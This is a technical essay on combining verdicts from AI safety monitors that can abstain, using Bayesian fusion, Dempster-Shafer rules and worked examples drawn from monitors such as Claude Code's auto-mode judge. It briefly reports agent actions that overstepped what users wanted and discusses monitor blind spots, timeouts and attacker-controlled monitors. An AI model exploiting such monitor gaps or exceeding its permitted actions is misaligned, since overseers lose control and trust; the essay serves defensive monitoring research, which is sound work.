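# Combining the verdicts of AI monitors that can abstain: Bayesian fusion, Dempster-Shafer combination and selective classification

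## Monitors that can say "I don't know", and the problem of combining them

An AI monitor is an automated tool that examines what another AI system writes, does or computes internally and returns a verdict. The verdict is a flag if the case looks harmful and a clear if it looks safe. Some monitors can also abstain, which means their verdict is "I don't know". Companies increasingly run several monitors on the same system because one often catches what another misses. They then need a fusion rule, which is a procedure for turning several verdicts into one conclusion or action. Abstentions make the rule harder to choose because their meaning is less clear. A flag suggests harm and a clear suggests safety, but an abstention can mean that the monitor crashed or that it examined everything and found strong evidence on both sides.

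### Kinds of monitor

The most flexible kind of monitor is the model judge, a language model that reads a record of what the AI system did and answers a question about it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that guards Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent runs commands on a user's computer, and the judge decides in the user's place whether the riskier ones go ahead. It first answers yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, it reviews the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two passes together blocked 0.4%. However, the second pass also increased the share of misses, from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions that had overstepped what the user wanted.

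A trained classifier learns one sorting task from labelled examples. It typically returns a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag or a clear. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with things like chemical and biological weapons, are one example. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples that it generated from a set of plain-language rules, according to its January 2026 post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

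A probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. The model produces these numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation, and it can react before any harmful text exists. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to work from 2016 that used probes to find out what information a model's internal states hold. Researchers later turned them into safety monitors.

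Anthropic's January 2026 system combines a probe with a classifier. The probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, where the probe and classifier judge them together. Sending a case to a stronger tool or to a person is called escalation. It lets the first stage flag exchanges more readily, because a false alarm there leads to some extra computing rather than a refusal. Over a month of traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries. The company also found that the probe and the classifier detected different things, which is the main reason to combine monitors.

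A monitor that escalates a case to a person may be handing it to a weaker judge. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one planted, clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission requests of a coding session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the model judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product, so the gap may be a different size in ordinary use. The decline is still a problem for any scheme that sends its unanswered cases to people, because each request leaves them with less attention for the next.

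### Why a monitor abstains

Often the tool has simply failed. Anthropic's *Error reference* for Claude Code lists the message shown in such cases, which is that auto mode "cannot determine the safety of" an action. The causes that Anthropic documented by late 2026 include timeouts, overloaded servers, an answer that the software could not parse, and a conversation too long for the judge to read. A separate safety filter can also block the judge's request because something earlier in the conversation triggered the filter.

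Claude Code responds differently to different failures. After a timeout, the agent usually tries again. If the conversation is too long and a user is present, the software can ask them to approve the action. If the safety filter intervened, Claude Code denies the action but tells the agent that the denial doesn't mean the action was judged unsafe. It also leaves the denial out of the count of blocks that can pause auto mode. Older versions counted it and gave the agent the same message as for a genuine block, so the agent couldn't tell an abstention from a flag.

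A case can also lie outside a monitor's scope. Designers often decide in advance which cases do. For example, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out which actions never reach the judge. With a few exceptions, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder without any check. The judge gives no verdict on these actions, and the system treats the missing verdict as a clear.

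Missing evidence is a separate problem, in which the monitor examines the case but lacks a fact. Claude Code's judge never sees the output of the agent's tools, which keeps hostile text in a file or web page away from it. Suppose the agent wants to delete a whole folder whose name came only from the output of an earlier command. The judge cannot identify the folder, so it blocks the deletion until the agent writes out the path or the user names it. But when the judge cannot determine whether a code repository is public or private, it does not block for that reason alone and applies its other rules. Anthropic thus treats ignorance as a flag in the first case and gives it no weight in the second. Both choices are defensible, but someone had to make them by hand for each rule.

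Finally, the evidence can be complete but conflicting. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied model judges that check factual claims and may answer "conflicting" or "not enough evidence" as well as "supports" or "refutes". For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, the evidence refuted it for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. Xu separates "conflicting" from "not enough evidence" because further searching may resolve a lack of evidence but can't resolve a conflict in complete evidence. An operator who receives only "I don't know" can't tell whether more searching is worthwhile. Judges also often pick a side even when both labels are available.

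*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of eight situations in which an AI agent should hold back from acting. Even the best agent it tested got this right on only 59.5% of paired tasks. Several of the situations also apply readily to monitors, including tool failure, insufficient tools and conflicting evidence. High stakes, which are also on the list, apply less well because a monitor's job is to report on the case, while the fusion rule should account for how serious a mistake would be.

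Some monitoring software has no separate verdict for "I don't know". *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a library for running probes on live models, in which a probe can signal "continue", "flag" or "abort". If an operator sets a deadline and the probe misses it, the software substitutes a signal that the operator chose beforehand, either "continue" (failing open) or "abort" (failing closed). Khatri considers failing open suitable for quality monitors and failing closed suitable for safety gates. In both cases, the substituted signal enters the decision as if the probe had given it.

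### "50% likely" and "no idea"

Recording an abstention as a 50% probability of harm can be a strong claim. Suppose the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, is 1%. Raising the probability from 1% to 50% requires evidence that is 99 times as probable in a harmful case as in a safe one. A monitor that crashed has provided no evidence, so the probability of harm is still 1%, unless crashes themselves are more common on harmful cases.

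The mistake distorts the combined estimate. Suppose one monitor puts the probability of harm at 2% and another times out. If the software stores the timeout as 50% and averages the two numbers, it gets 26%, thirteen times the estimate of the only monitor that examined the case.

An even split is also an unstable way to represent ignorance, because the probability of harm depends on how the possibilities are divided. With two possibilities, harmful and safe, the probability of harm is 50%. If the harmful cases are divided into deliberate sabotage and honest mistakes, an even split over the three possibilities raises it to two thirds, although nobody has learned anything new about the case.

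A single scale of confidence cannot represent this distinction. Xu traces the use of such scales to Chow's 1957 rule for machines that recognise printed characters, which has the machine abstain whenever no character is probable enough. Under a rule like that, a 50% probability leads to the same abstention whether it comes from carefully balanced evidence or someone typed it in as a default.

### Three monitors and one case

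Suppose three monitors, A, B and C, check the same stream of cases, 1% of which are harmful. The table gives the chance of each verdict. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Monitor | Verdict | Chance if harmful | Chance if safe | Likelihood ratio | Verdict on this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | flag | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | ✓ |
| A | clear | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.12 | |
| A | abstain | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | |
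| B | flag | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | |
| B | clear | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.29 | ✓ |
| B | abstain | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | |
| C | flag | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | |
| C | clear | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.12 | |
| C | abstain | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | ✓ |

On the case at hand, A flags, B clears and C abstains.

The likelihood ratio of a verdict is its probability when the case is harmful divided by its probability when the case is safe. A flag from A has a ratio of 0.70 / 0.05 = 14, which is evidence of harm. A clear from B has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.70, or about 0.29, which is evidence of safety because it is below 1. The error rates Anthropic published for its judge imply a ratio of about 11 for a block by the quick pass and about 200 for a block by both passes, but these figures are rough because the data included only 52 harmful actions.

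Even with a ratio of 14, most of A's flags can be wrong when the base rate is low. Of 10,000 cases, 100 are harmful, and A flags 70 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 safe cases, or 495 false alarms, so only about one in eight of its flags is right.

Coverage is the share of cases on which a monitor gives an answer. C's coverage is nearly 90% overall but only 60% on harmful cases. This pattern is quite plausible. The safety filter that can stop Claude Code's judge from answering reacts to the conversation's content, so it probably triggers more often in conversations that need checking.

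When one monitor flags a case, one clears it and one abstains, simple voting rules give different results. A majority vote among the monitors that answered is a tie, so the outcome depends on the software's tie-break rule. (Xu used a panel of three judges and labelled ties "conflicting".) Counting the abstention as a clear passes the case by two votes to one, while counting it as a flag stops the case by the same margin.

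The two conventions about silence give very different results over many cases. On the same 10,000 cases, C alone catches 50 of the 100 harmful cases and raises 495 false alarms if silence counts as a clear. If silence counts as a flag, it catches 90 and raises 1,485 false alarms.

### Three schemes

Bayesian fusion starts from the base rate of harm. In its simplest form, it multiplies the corresponding odds by the likelihood ratio of each monitor's verdict, including abstentions, then converts the result to a probability of harm. Its accuracy depends on how well the base rate and likelihood ratios are estimated and on whether the monitors tend to err on the same cases.

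Dempster-Shafer combination, named after the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, divides one unit of support per monitor among "harmful", "safe" and "harmful or safe". Support for "harmful or safe" favours neither side. To combine the monitors, the method multiplies their shares together, discards the products in which they contradict each other, and scales up the rest to total one.

In selective classification, a system answers only when its confidence score passes a threshold, and it escalates all other cases. The designers set the threshold using labelled cases, to keep the error rate among answered cases below a chosen limit.

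The case in the table raises the same questions for all three methods. Does C's abstention change the conclusion, leave it unchanged, or send the case to someone else? When A flags the case and B clears it, do their verdicts cancel out, does the better monitor's verdict prevail, or is the disagreement itself a reason to withhold a verdict? And if one of the three monitors is broken or controlled by an attacker, how much can that monitor alone change the result?

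## The theory of Bayesian fusion: an abstention is treated as evidence

Bayesian fusion multiplies the odds of harm by the likelihood ratio of each verdict. An abstention also has a likelihood ratio, so if a monitor abstains more often on harmful cases than on harmless ones, its abstention is evidence of harm.

### The product rule

Suppose monitors A, B and C return the verdicts a, b and c. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the case is harmful (the bar means "given"):

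P(harmful | a, b, c) = P(harmful) × P(a, b, c | harmful) / P(a, b, c)

The same formula with "safe" in place of "harmful" gives the probability that the case is safe. Dividing one by the other cancels P(a, b, c) and leaves odds:

odds after the verdicts = odds before × P(a, b, c | harmful) / P(a, b, c | safe)

To use this directly, an operator would need to know how often each of the 27 possible combinations of verdicts occurs on harmful and on safe cases. The simple form of the rule avoids this by assuming conditional independence: among harmful cases, one monitor's verdict gives no information about another's, and the same holds among safe cases. The last fraction then splits into one likelihood ratio per monitor:

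odds after = odds before × ratio of a × ratio of b × ratio of c

Monitors that make the same mistakes violate this assumption. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends the rule to such monitors.

The derivation holds however many verdicts a monitor can return, so an abstention counts as a third verdict with its own likelihood ratio.

In the running example, the odds of harm start at 1 to 99. A's flag multiplies them by 14, B's clear by 2/7 and C's abstention by 4. The product is 16, so the odds become 16 to 99, a probability of 13.9%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of a million cases, 10,000 are harmful, and 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 5.6% of those, or 560, produce this combination of verdicts. Of the 990,000 safe cases, 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.35%, or 3,465, produce it. So 560 of the 4,025 cases with this combination are harmful, which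 is 13.9%.

The result depends heavily on how the software reads C's silence:

| Reading of C's silence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| As a clear | 0.12 | 0.5% |
| Ignored | 1 | 3.9% |
| As an abstention, with its measured ratio | 4 | 13.9% |
| As a flag | 10 | 28.8% |
| As a report that harm is 50% likely | 99 | 80% |

The last row is the mistake of storing a timeout as 50%, a default that outweighs A's flag seven times over.

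These differences can change whether the operator stops the case. If the operator considers a missed harm ten times as bad as a false alarm, it should stop any case whose odds of harm exceed 1 to 10. Odds of 16 to 99 are above that limit, but the odds of 4 to 99 that result from ignoring C are below it.

### Sensors that save their messages

Electrical engineers worked out this rule for networks in which each sensor sends its own decision to a fusion centre. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best way to combine the decisions when each sensor's decision rule is fixed. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) writes the rule in logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A sensor that reports a target adds log((1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate), and one that reports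 nothing adds log(miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)). The centre compares the total with a threshold that depends on the base rate and on how bad each type of error is.

With natural logarithms, the running example becomes −4.60 + 2.64 − 1.25 + 1.39 = −1.82, which corresponds to the same odds of 16 to 99. The sum is a weighted vote in which, as *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) puts it, the more reliable nodes get larger weights.

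According to *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026), Chair and Varshney's rule is optimal only if the decisions are fixed, binary and conditionally independent, and the centre has their probabilities. Even then, the rule is optimal only for the information that the decisions retain. If a classifier flags everything with a score above 0.5, the centre cannot distinguish a score of 0.51 from one of 0.99.

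Researchers added silence to the theory because transmitting uses energy and bandwidth. In *Censoring sensors*, Rago, Willett and Bar-Shalom (1996) studied sensors that send only informative readings. They showed that, if the sensors are conditionally independent and there is a limit on how often they can transmit, the error rate is lowest when each sensor stays silent whenever the likelihood ratio of its reading falls in a single interval. *Censoring for Improved Sensing Performance in Infrastructure-less Cognitive Radio Networks* (2015) describes a version with two thresholds, in which a node records 1 above the upper threshold, −1 below the lower one and 0 in between.

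The likelihood ratio of an abstention is an average of the ratios of all the readings that the sensor withholds, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. If a sensor withholds readings with ratios between 0.5 and 2, an abstention can at most double or halve the odds, and ignoring it does little harm. If the sensor withholds everything below 2, it reports only when it detects something, so an abstention is evidence that nothing is there.

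C's abstentions have a likelihood ratio of 4, which is higher than we would expect if C abstained only when its evidence was weak. Something else, such as a safety filter, may be blocking its verdicts. Or its designers may have set it to abstain when the *probability* of harm is near 50%. With a base rate of 1%, a well-calibrated monitor that abstains at probabilities between 30% and 70% does so when its evidence has a likelihood ratio between about 42 and 231. An abstention would then be stronger evidence of harm than a flag from A.

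### When silence can be ignored

A fusion rule can ignore an abstention if the monitor is equally likely to abstain on harmful and safe cases. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so multiplying the odds by it doesn't change them. Monitor B meets this condition because it abstains on 20% of harmful cases and 20% of safe ones.

One monitor can produce both sorts of abstention. Suppose C times out on 4% of harmful cases and 4% of safe ones, and a safety filter blocks it on a further 36% of harmful cases and 6% of safe ones. These add up to the 40% and 10% in the table. A timeout has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability of harm in the example at 3.9%. A filter block has a ratio of 6 and raises it to 19.5%. An operator who records only "abstain" gets 13.9% either way, so logging the reason is worthwhile.

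*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between abstaining because a case is ambiguous and abstaining because it is unlike anything in the training data. Unfamiliar cases include inputs designed to mislead the model, so for a safety monitor the second kind of abstention may well have the higher likelihood ratio, but this has to be measured for each monitor.

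Statisticians call this the problem of missing data. In 1976 Donald Rubin described when an analyst can ignore the process that made values go missing. Roughly, given the observed data, the chance that a value is missing must not depend on the value itself. The process must also share no parameters with the model the analyst wants to estimate.

The phrase "accounted for the observed data" matters for monitors. Suppose C abstains on 60% of long conversations and 5% of short ones, whatever they contain, and that 7 in 11 harmful conversations are long but only 1 in 11 safe ones. C then abstains on 40% of harmful cases and 10% of safe ones, as in the table. If the fusion rule receives only the verdicts, it should give C's abstention a likelihood ratio of 4. If it also receives the length, a long conversation has a likelihood ratio of 7 and the abstention adds no evidence. Multiplying by both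 7 and 4 would count the length twice.

Rubin's condition about shared parameters is easy to overlook. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, examine it for a classifier that learns by requesting labels from a person who may decline. They assume that, given the visible features of a case, declining doesn't depend on its true class. A refusal therefore gives no further evidence about that case. But if people tend to decline close calls, it does help to locate the boundary between the classes. The expected information from one request is

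r × J + r(1 − r) × qqᵀ

where r is the chance of an answer, J is the information in a label, and q measures how sensitive the odds of an answer are to the parameters. The second term is the information from seeing whether the person answers. It contributes nothing about the classifier if the chance of an answer doesn't depend on the classifier's parameters, or if that dependence looks just like the person's own habits of answering.

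The practical gain was modest. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan replayed real human abstentions on consumer complaints and compared their method with one that only discounts requests likely to go unanswered. Their method had a lower error rate at the two largest labelling budgets, but at the smallest budget a standard method that requests labels for the most uncertain cases did better. The replay compared complete methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using abstentions as evidence. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016) presents a more extreme case, an algorithm that can find the boundary from the rising rate of abstention alone.

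### Estimating the tables without labels

The product rule needs a table of verdict rates for each monitor, and few operators have enough labelled cases to measure one. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* describes how to estimate error rates without labelled cases, by counting how often each detector disagrees with the combined decision of all the others.

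This can work because how often monitors agree carries information about their accuracy. Suppose three monitors always answer, make independent errors and are as accurate on harmful cases as on safe ones. Monitors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Under these assumptions, each result is the product of the two monitors' scores, where a monitor's score is twice its accuracy minus 1. The square of monitor 1's score is therefore 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so its score is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same method gives accuracies of 80% for monitor 2 and 70% for monitor 3.

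A score of −0.8 has the same square as 0.8, so the data fit equally well if the monitors are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Agreement between the monitors alone can't rule that out, so we have to assume that most of them are better than chance.

Dawid and Skene published the classic general method in 1979. It estimates a separate table for each source, and nothing prevents that table from having a column for abstentions. For monitors, it runs as follows:

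1. Give every case a provisional probability of harm, for example the share of flags among the monitors that answered.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional labels and count each monitor's verdicts. A case with a probability of 13.9% counts as 0.139 of a harmful case and 0.861 of a safe one. The counts give each monitor's table, and the average probability gives the base rate.
3. Apply the product rule with these tables to get a new probability for every case.
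4. Repeat the counting and the product rule until the probabilities settle.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the method to language-model judges with two possible verdicts. Its implementation stops after 200 rounds, or earlier once a round changes no probability by more than one part in ten million. It then assigns the two verdicts to the two groups of cases in whichever way agrees better with the majority vote. The method inherits the product rule's independence assumption, which *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) sets out to relax.

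Rare harms make the estimation much harder. In the running example, A and B flag the same case about 92 times in every 10,000. If their flags were unrelated, this would happen about 59 times. The method has to learn from the excess of about 32 cases, and chance alone moves the count of shared flags by about 10 in either direction.

Data programming applies the same idea to short programs instead of people. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) calls these programs labelling functions. Each one labels the cases it recognises and abstains on the rest. In the basic model, a function answers with probability β and, when it does, is right with probability α. Data programming finds the values of α and β that make the observed answers and abstentions most probable, then uses them to calculate a probability for each label.

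This model lets functions abstain, but the chance of an abstention is 1 − β for both classes, so its likelihood ratio is always 1 and it is not evidence about the class. The basic model also assumes a base rate of 50%. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned data programming into a complete system and kept the assumption that whether a function answers doesn't depend on the true class. Even with A's and B's exact tables and the right base rate, such a model would still put the running example at 3.9%.

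One of Snorkel's own examples casts doubt on the assumption. To help decide whether a sentence reports that a chemical causes a disease, a labelling function looks for the word "causes" between the two names and abstains if it isn't there. Sentences that do report a causal link probably contain the word more often, so its absence should be weak evidence against a link. Ignoring that evidence may be tolerable with dozens of functions and fairly balanced classes, but it is riskier with three monitors and a filter that makes one of them abstain mainly on harmful cases.

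Abstentions also limit how much weighting can help in Snorkel. With positive weights, a weighted vote can differ from a plain majority only where the labeling functions disagree, which is rare when most of them abstain. In five applications with 1.2 to 2.3 answers per case on average, learned weights improved label accuracy by 0.1 to 7 percentage points.

### Experiments with AI judges and verifiers

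*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) tested the product rule on 33 verifiers, which were language-model judges and reward models (models trained to score answers). Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics and knowledge tests. The paper's system, Weaver, converted every score into a yes or no, estimated the verifiers' accuracies mainly from how often pairs of them agreed, and picked the answer it rated most likely to be correct. The base rate came from labels on about 1% of the questions.

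Weaver picked a correct answer 87.7% of the time. Choosing the most common answer, without any verifiers, was correct 72.2% of the time, and using a plain average of ten highly ranked reward models was correct 69.1% of the time. Some of Weaver's gain over the most common answer comes from having verifiers at all, so that comparison overstates the benefit of weighting them. The experiment supports the product rule and the label-free estimates, but it does not test how to treat abstentions because these verifiers could not abstain.

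A later paper, *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026), did include abstentions. GPT-5.4 wrote 50 small checking programs for each of 26 design tasks, such as a bedroom with matching nightstands, and each program could return true, false or abstain. The team combined the programs' verdicts using a version of Weaver that allows abstentions and about ten labelled layouts per task. Weaver's F1 score, which is high only if a verifier finds most of the good layouts and accepts few bad ones, averaged 0.84 on rooms and 0.79 on posters. A majority vote among the programs that didn't abstain averaged 0.79 and 0.62.

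The advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues replaced the programs with a panel of four language models that judged the layouts directly. Weaver scored 0.25 against the majority vote's 0.49 on written descriptions of rooms, and 0.26 against 0.35 on pictures of rooms. It also scored lower than the vote on pictures of posters and tied with it on their descriptions. The method assumes that every verifier is better than chance and that their votes differ enough to be informative, and four weak judges may well meet neither condition. A plain vote may be safer for a small panel of monitors on a task that is hard for them.

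*Count Evidence, Not Sentences* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) treats uncertainty as a matter of degree. A language model judged each sentence of a long social media post. The fusion rule shrank each sentence's log-odds towards zero, more so when the model was less certain, and then added them up. On 8,358 posts in Chinese and English, this method beat the best of three simpler ones by 4.5 percentage points on average across five models.

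That rule gives a judgment of 50% no weight, which is right only when both classes are equally common. Language-model judges are also often overconfident, as *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) notes, so using their stated probabilities without correction is risky. A table of measured verdict rates avoids both problems because it records how often a judge gives each verdict on harmful and safe cases, regardless of its stated confidence.

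### Objections and replies

Operators seldom know the base rate, and it can change, but the product rule keeps it separate from the evidence. The verdicts in the running example multiply the odds of harm by 16 at any base rate, so an operator can try several base rates. The probability of harm is 1.6% if one case in a thousand is harmful and 45.7% if one in twenty is. This works only if the monitors' tables stay the same when the base rate changes. A comparison of fusion schemes on 1,000 court cases also had a mismatched base rate.

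An operator can also estimate the base rate from the verdicts themselves. Monitor A should flag 5% of safe cases and 70% of harmful ones, so if it flags 5.65% of all cases, 1% of them are harmful. If the figure rises to 8.25%, the base rate has apparently risen to 5%. But a small change in the monitor can distort this estimate. If A's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 5.65% and nothing else changed, the estimated base rate would double. Having people carefully label a regular sample of cases is slower, but it can distinguish a change in the base rate from a change in the monitor.

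Estimates based on only a few cases can also be inaccurate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that weights fitted only to the labelled 1% of their data were 20.1% less accurate on average than weights fitted to all the labels. Safety monitors have a similar problem because confirmed harmful cases are scarce. Anthropic, for example, had only 52 for measuring how often its judge missed harmful cases.

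A Bayesian can reply by replacing each rate in the table with a distribution over its possible values. Suppose the 40% rate at which C abstains on harmful cases comes from 4 abstentions in 10 cases. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is now a 90% chance that the true rate is between 20% and 65%. With the other figures held fixed, that range gives a likelihood ratio between 2 and 6.5 and a probability of harm between 7.5% and 20.8%. Averaging over the whole distribution gives 14.4%, close to the original 13.9%, but the range shows how much the estimate could change with more labelled data.

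A distribution also prevents a small sample from producing certainty. If C had never abstained in those 10 harmful cases, the raw rate would be zero, and a single abstention would bring the probability of harm to zero, whatever A and B reported. With the distribution, the estimated rate is 1 in 12 and the ratio is 0.83, so an abstention lowers the odds of harm only slightly. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* cites work from 2024 that applied this kind of reasoning to language-model judges, calibrating them with a Bayesian version of Dawid and Skene's method.

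A final objection is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. If all three monitors time out for reasons unrelated to the case, none of them has assessed it, and the probability of harm stays at 1%. If A clears the case, C flags it and B abstains, two fairly good monitors contradict each other, but the likelihood ratios nearly cancel and the probability is 1.2%. An operator who sees only the percentages would treat the two situations alike. Critics of Bayesian methods make a related complaint using the false confidence theorem, which concerns high probabilities assigned to false statements.

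Bayesians can answer that the two situations differ in what further checks would do. After the timeouts, a single flag from rerunning A would raise the probability to 12.4%, so a second attempt takes little effort and could be useful. After the contradiction, A and C have already returned their verdicts, so the operator needs a different monitor or a person. The software can calculate this difference if it keeps the individual verdicts and their ratios, but the final percentage alone is not enough.

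## The theory of Dempster-Shafer combination: ignorance gets its own weight

Dempster-Shafer theory records how much evidence is missing by the weight it assigns to "harmful or safe". Dempster published the underlying mathematics in 1967, and Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in 1976.

### Masses and witnesses

The theory begins with a frame, which is the full list of mutually exclusive possibilities, here harmful and safe. A mass function divides one unit of support among the sets of possibilities in the frame and gives nothing to the empty set. Two further quantities follow from it, which He, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *FNBT*, define as follows:

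belief in X = total mass of all sets contained in X

plausibility of X = total mass of all sets that overlap with X

The belief in X is the total mass that supports X, and the plausibility of X is the total mass that doesn't contradict it. With only two possibilities, the belief in harm is the mass on "harmful". The plausibility of harm is that mass plus the ignorance mass, which is the mass on the whole frame.

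Suppose A's flag puts 0.8 on "harmful" and 0.2 on the whole frame. "Harmful" then has a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1, while "safe" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.2. An 80% probability of harm, by contrast, would imply a 20% probability that the case is safe.

Shafer (2013), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, explains the difference with a witness called Fred, who reports truthfully 80% of the time and otherwise says whatever comes to mind. Fred says that the streets are slippery. If he is being truthful, they are, but a careless remark is no evidence either way. His statement therefore justifies a belief of 0.8 that the streets are slippery and no belief that they aren't. *Belief in Belief Functions* (2013) explains that Bayesian theory is modelled on situations where chance determines the truth, while in Shafer's examples chance determines what the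 evidence means. For a monitor, a mass of 0.8 is the chance that its verdict on this case is reliable.

To use Fred's announcement, a Bayesian also needs the prior probability that the streets were slippery and how often Fred's careless remarks happen to be true. Shafer suspects that the second is often harder to supply. Similarly, an operator may know that a model judge misreads one conversation in five without knowing which verdict it tends to return when it does.

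### Dempster's rule

Suppose B's clear puts 0.6 on "safe" and 0.4 on the whole frame. (These masses are invented, like A's, and don't come from the table of verdict rates.) Dempster's rule multiplies each of A's masses by each of B's and gives the product to the overlap of the two sets:

| | B: safe, 0.6 | B: whole frame, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A: harmful, 0.8 | no overlap, 0.48 | harmful, 0.32 |
| A: whole frame, 0.2 | safe, 0.12 | whole frame, 0.08 |

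"Harmful" and "safe" have no overlap, so the 0.48 in that cell is the conflict, K. The rule discards it and scales up the rest:

combined mass of X = (sum of the products whose overlap is X) / (1 − K)

Dividing by 0.52 gives 0.615 for harmful, 0.231 for safe and 0.154 for ignorance. Harm has a belief of 0.615 and a plausibility of 0.769.

The witness story shows why the rule divides. If A and B fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are reliable is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. But they contradict each other, so at least one must be unreliable. The rule eliminates the impossible combination and rescales the probabilities of the others to sum to 1, which is ordinary conditioning. Shafer does the same calculation for Fred and a thermometer that has a 99% chance of working, with a reading that implies there is no ice. The belief that the streets are slippery drops from 0.8 to 0.04, and the belief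 that they aren't rises to 0.95.

C abstains, so it puts all its mass, 1, on the frame. Intersecting any set with the frame gives the same set, and multiplying by 1 leaves its mass the same, so C doesn't change the result. This is appropriate when an abstention is a random timeout, but not in the running example, where C's abstentions are evidence of harm.

When monitors agree, there is no conflict to discard. If B had flagged the case with a mass of 0.6, the flags would be uninformative only if both monitors were unreliable. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the belief in harm would be 0.92. *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013) equates this special case with a much older rule of Bernoulli's.

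The multiplication is valid only if the monitors' failures are independent. Shafer changes the example so that Fred can see the thermometer and has a 90% chance of being careless when it is broken. The belief that the streets are slippery then falls from 0.04 to 0.005, although each source, taken alone, is as reliable as before. Operators who know about such a link can model it explicitly, and the cautious rule is meant for cases where they don't know about it.

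In the example, A starts with an ignorance mass of 0.2 and B with 0.4, but combining their contradictory verdicts leaves only 0.154. An operator who saw only the combined masses would conclude that the disagreement had reduced the uncertainty, so K has to be reported alongside them. Lotfi Zadeh's counterexample shows how badly the result can mislead when K is close to 1.

### The link to Bayes' rule

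The overlap of two sets contains "harmful" only if both sets do. Before rescaling, the combined plausibility of harm is therefore the product of the separate plausibilities, 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. For "safe" it is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Rescaling divides both by 0.52 and leaves their ratio at 2, so the masses act like Bayesian evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the product of A's ratio of 5 and B's ratio of 0.4.

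We can treat the base rate as one more mass function, with 0.01 on "harmful" and 0.99 on "safe". Combining it with the others multiplies odds of 1 to 99 by 2, which gives a probability of harm of about 2%. The ignorance mass disappears because the base rate has no mass on the whole frame.

The operator in the previous section stops any case whose odds of harm exceed 1 to 10, so they would let this one through at a probability of 2%, but would stop it if they mistook the belief of 0.615 for a probability. The sensible course is to use the base rate for the decision and to store the earlier ignorance mass as a record of how much evidence there was.

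The gap is large because, when harm is rare, a flag is a reason to doubt the monitor. Suppose A is reliable on 8,000 of 10,000 cases and flags everything on the other 2,000. With a base rate of 1%, A raises 80 flags where it is reliable and 2,000 where it isn't, so only about 4% of its flags come from cases where it is reliable. Dempster's rule keeps the probability that A is reliable at 80% until the base rate is included.

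This monitor's flags have a likelihood ratio of 5, the value that the mass of 0.8 implied. If A instead flagged a random tenth of cases when unreliable, the ratio would be 41. The mass function therefore makes a cautious assumption about how often A flags when unreliable, a number that Shafer said we often lack. A Bayesian who can measure that number gets much stronger evidence from the same flag.

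The conversion also works in the other direction. A likelihood ratio r above 1 becomes a mass of 1 − 1/r on "harmful", and a ratio below 1 becomes a mass of 1 − r on "safe", with the remainder on the whole frame. The verdict rates in the running example give A's flag 0.93 on "harmful", B's clear 0.71 on "safe" and C's abstention 0.75 on "harmful". Combining these masses with the base rate yields 13.9%, the same answer as the product rule. Dempster-Shafer theory can therefore treat an abstention as evidence, but the operator needs the same table of verdict rates as for Bayesian fusion, and C's abstention no longer counts as ignorance.

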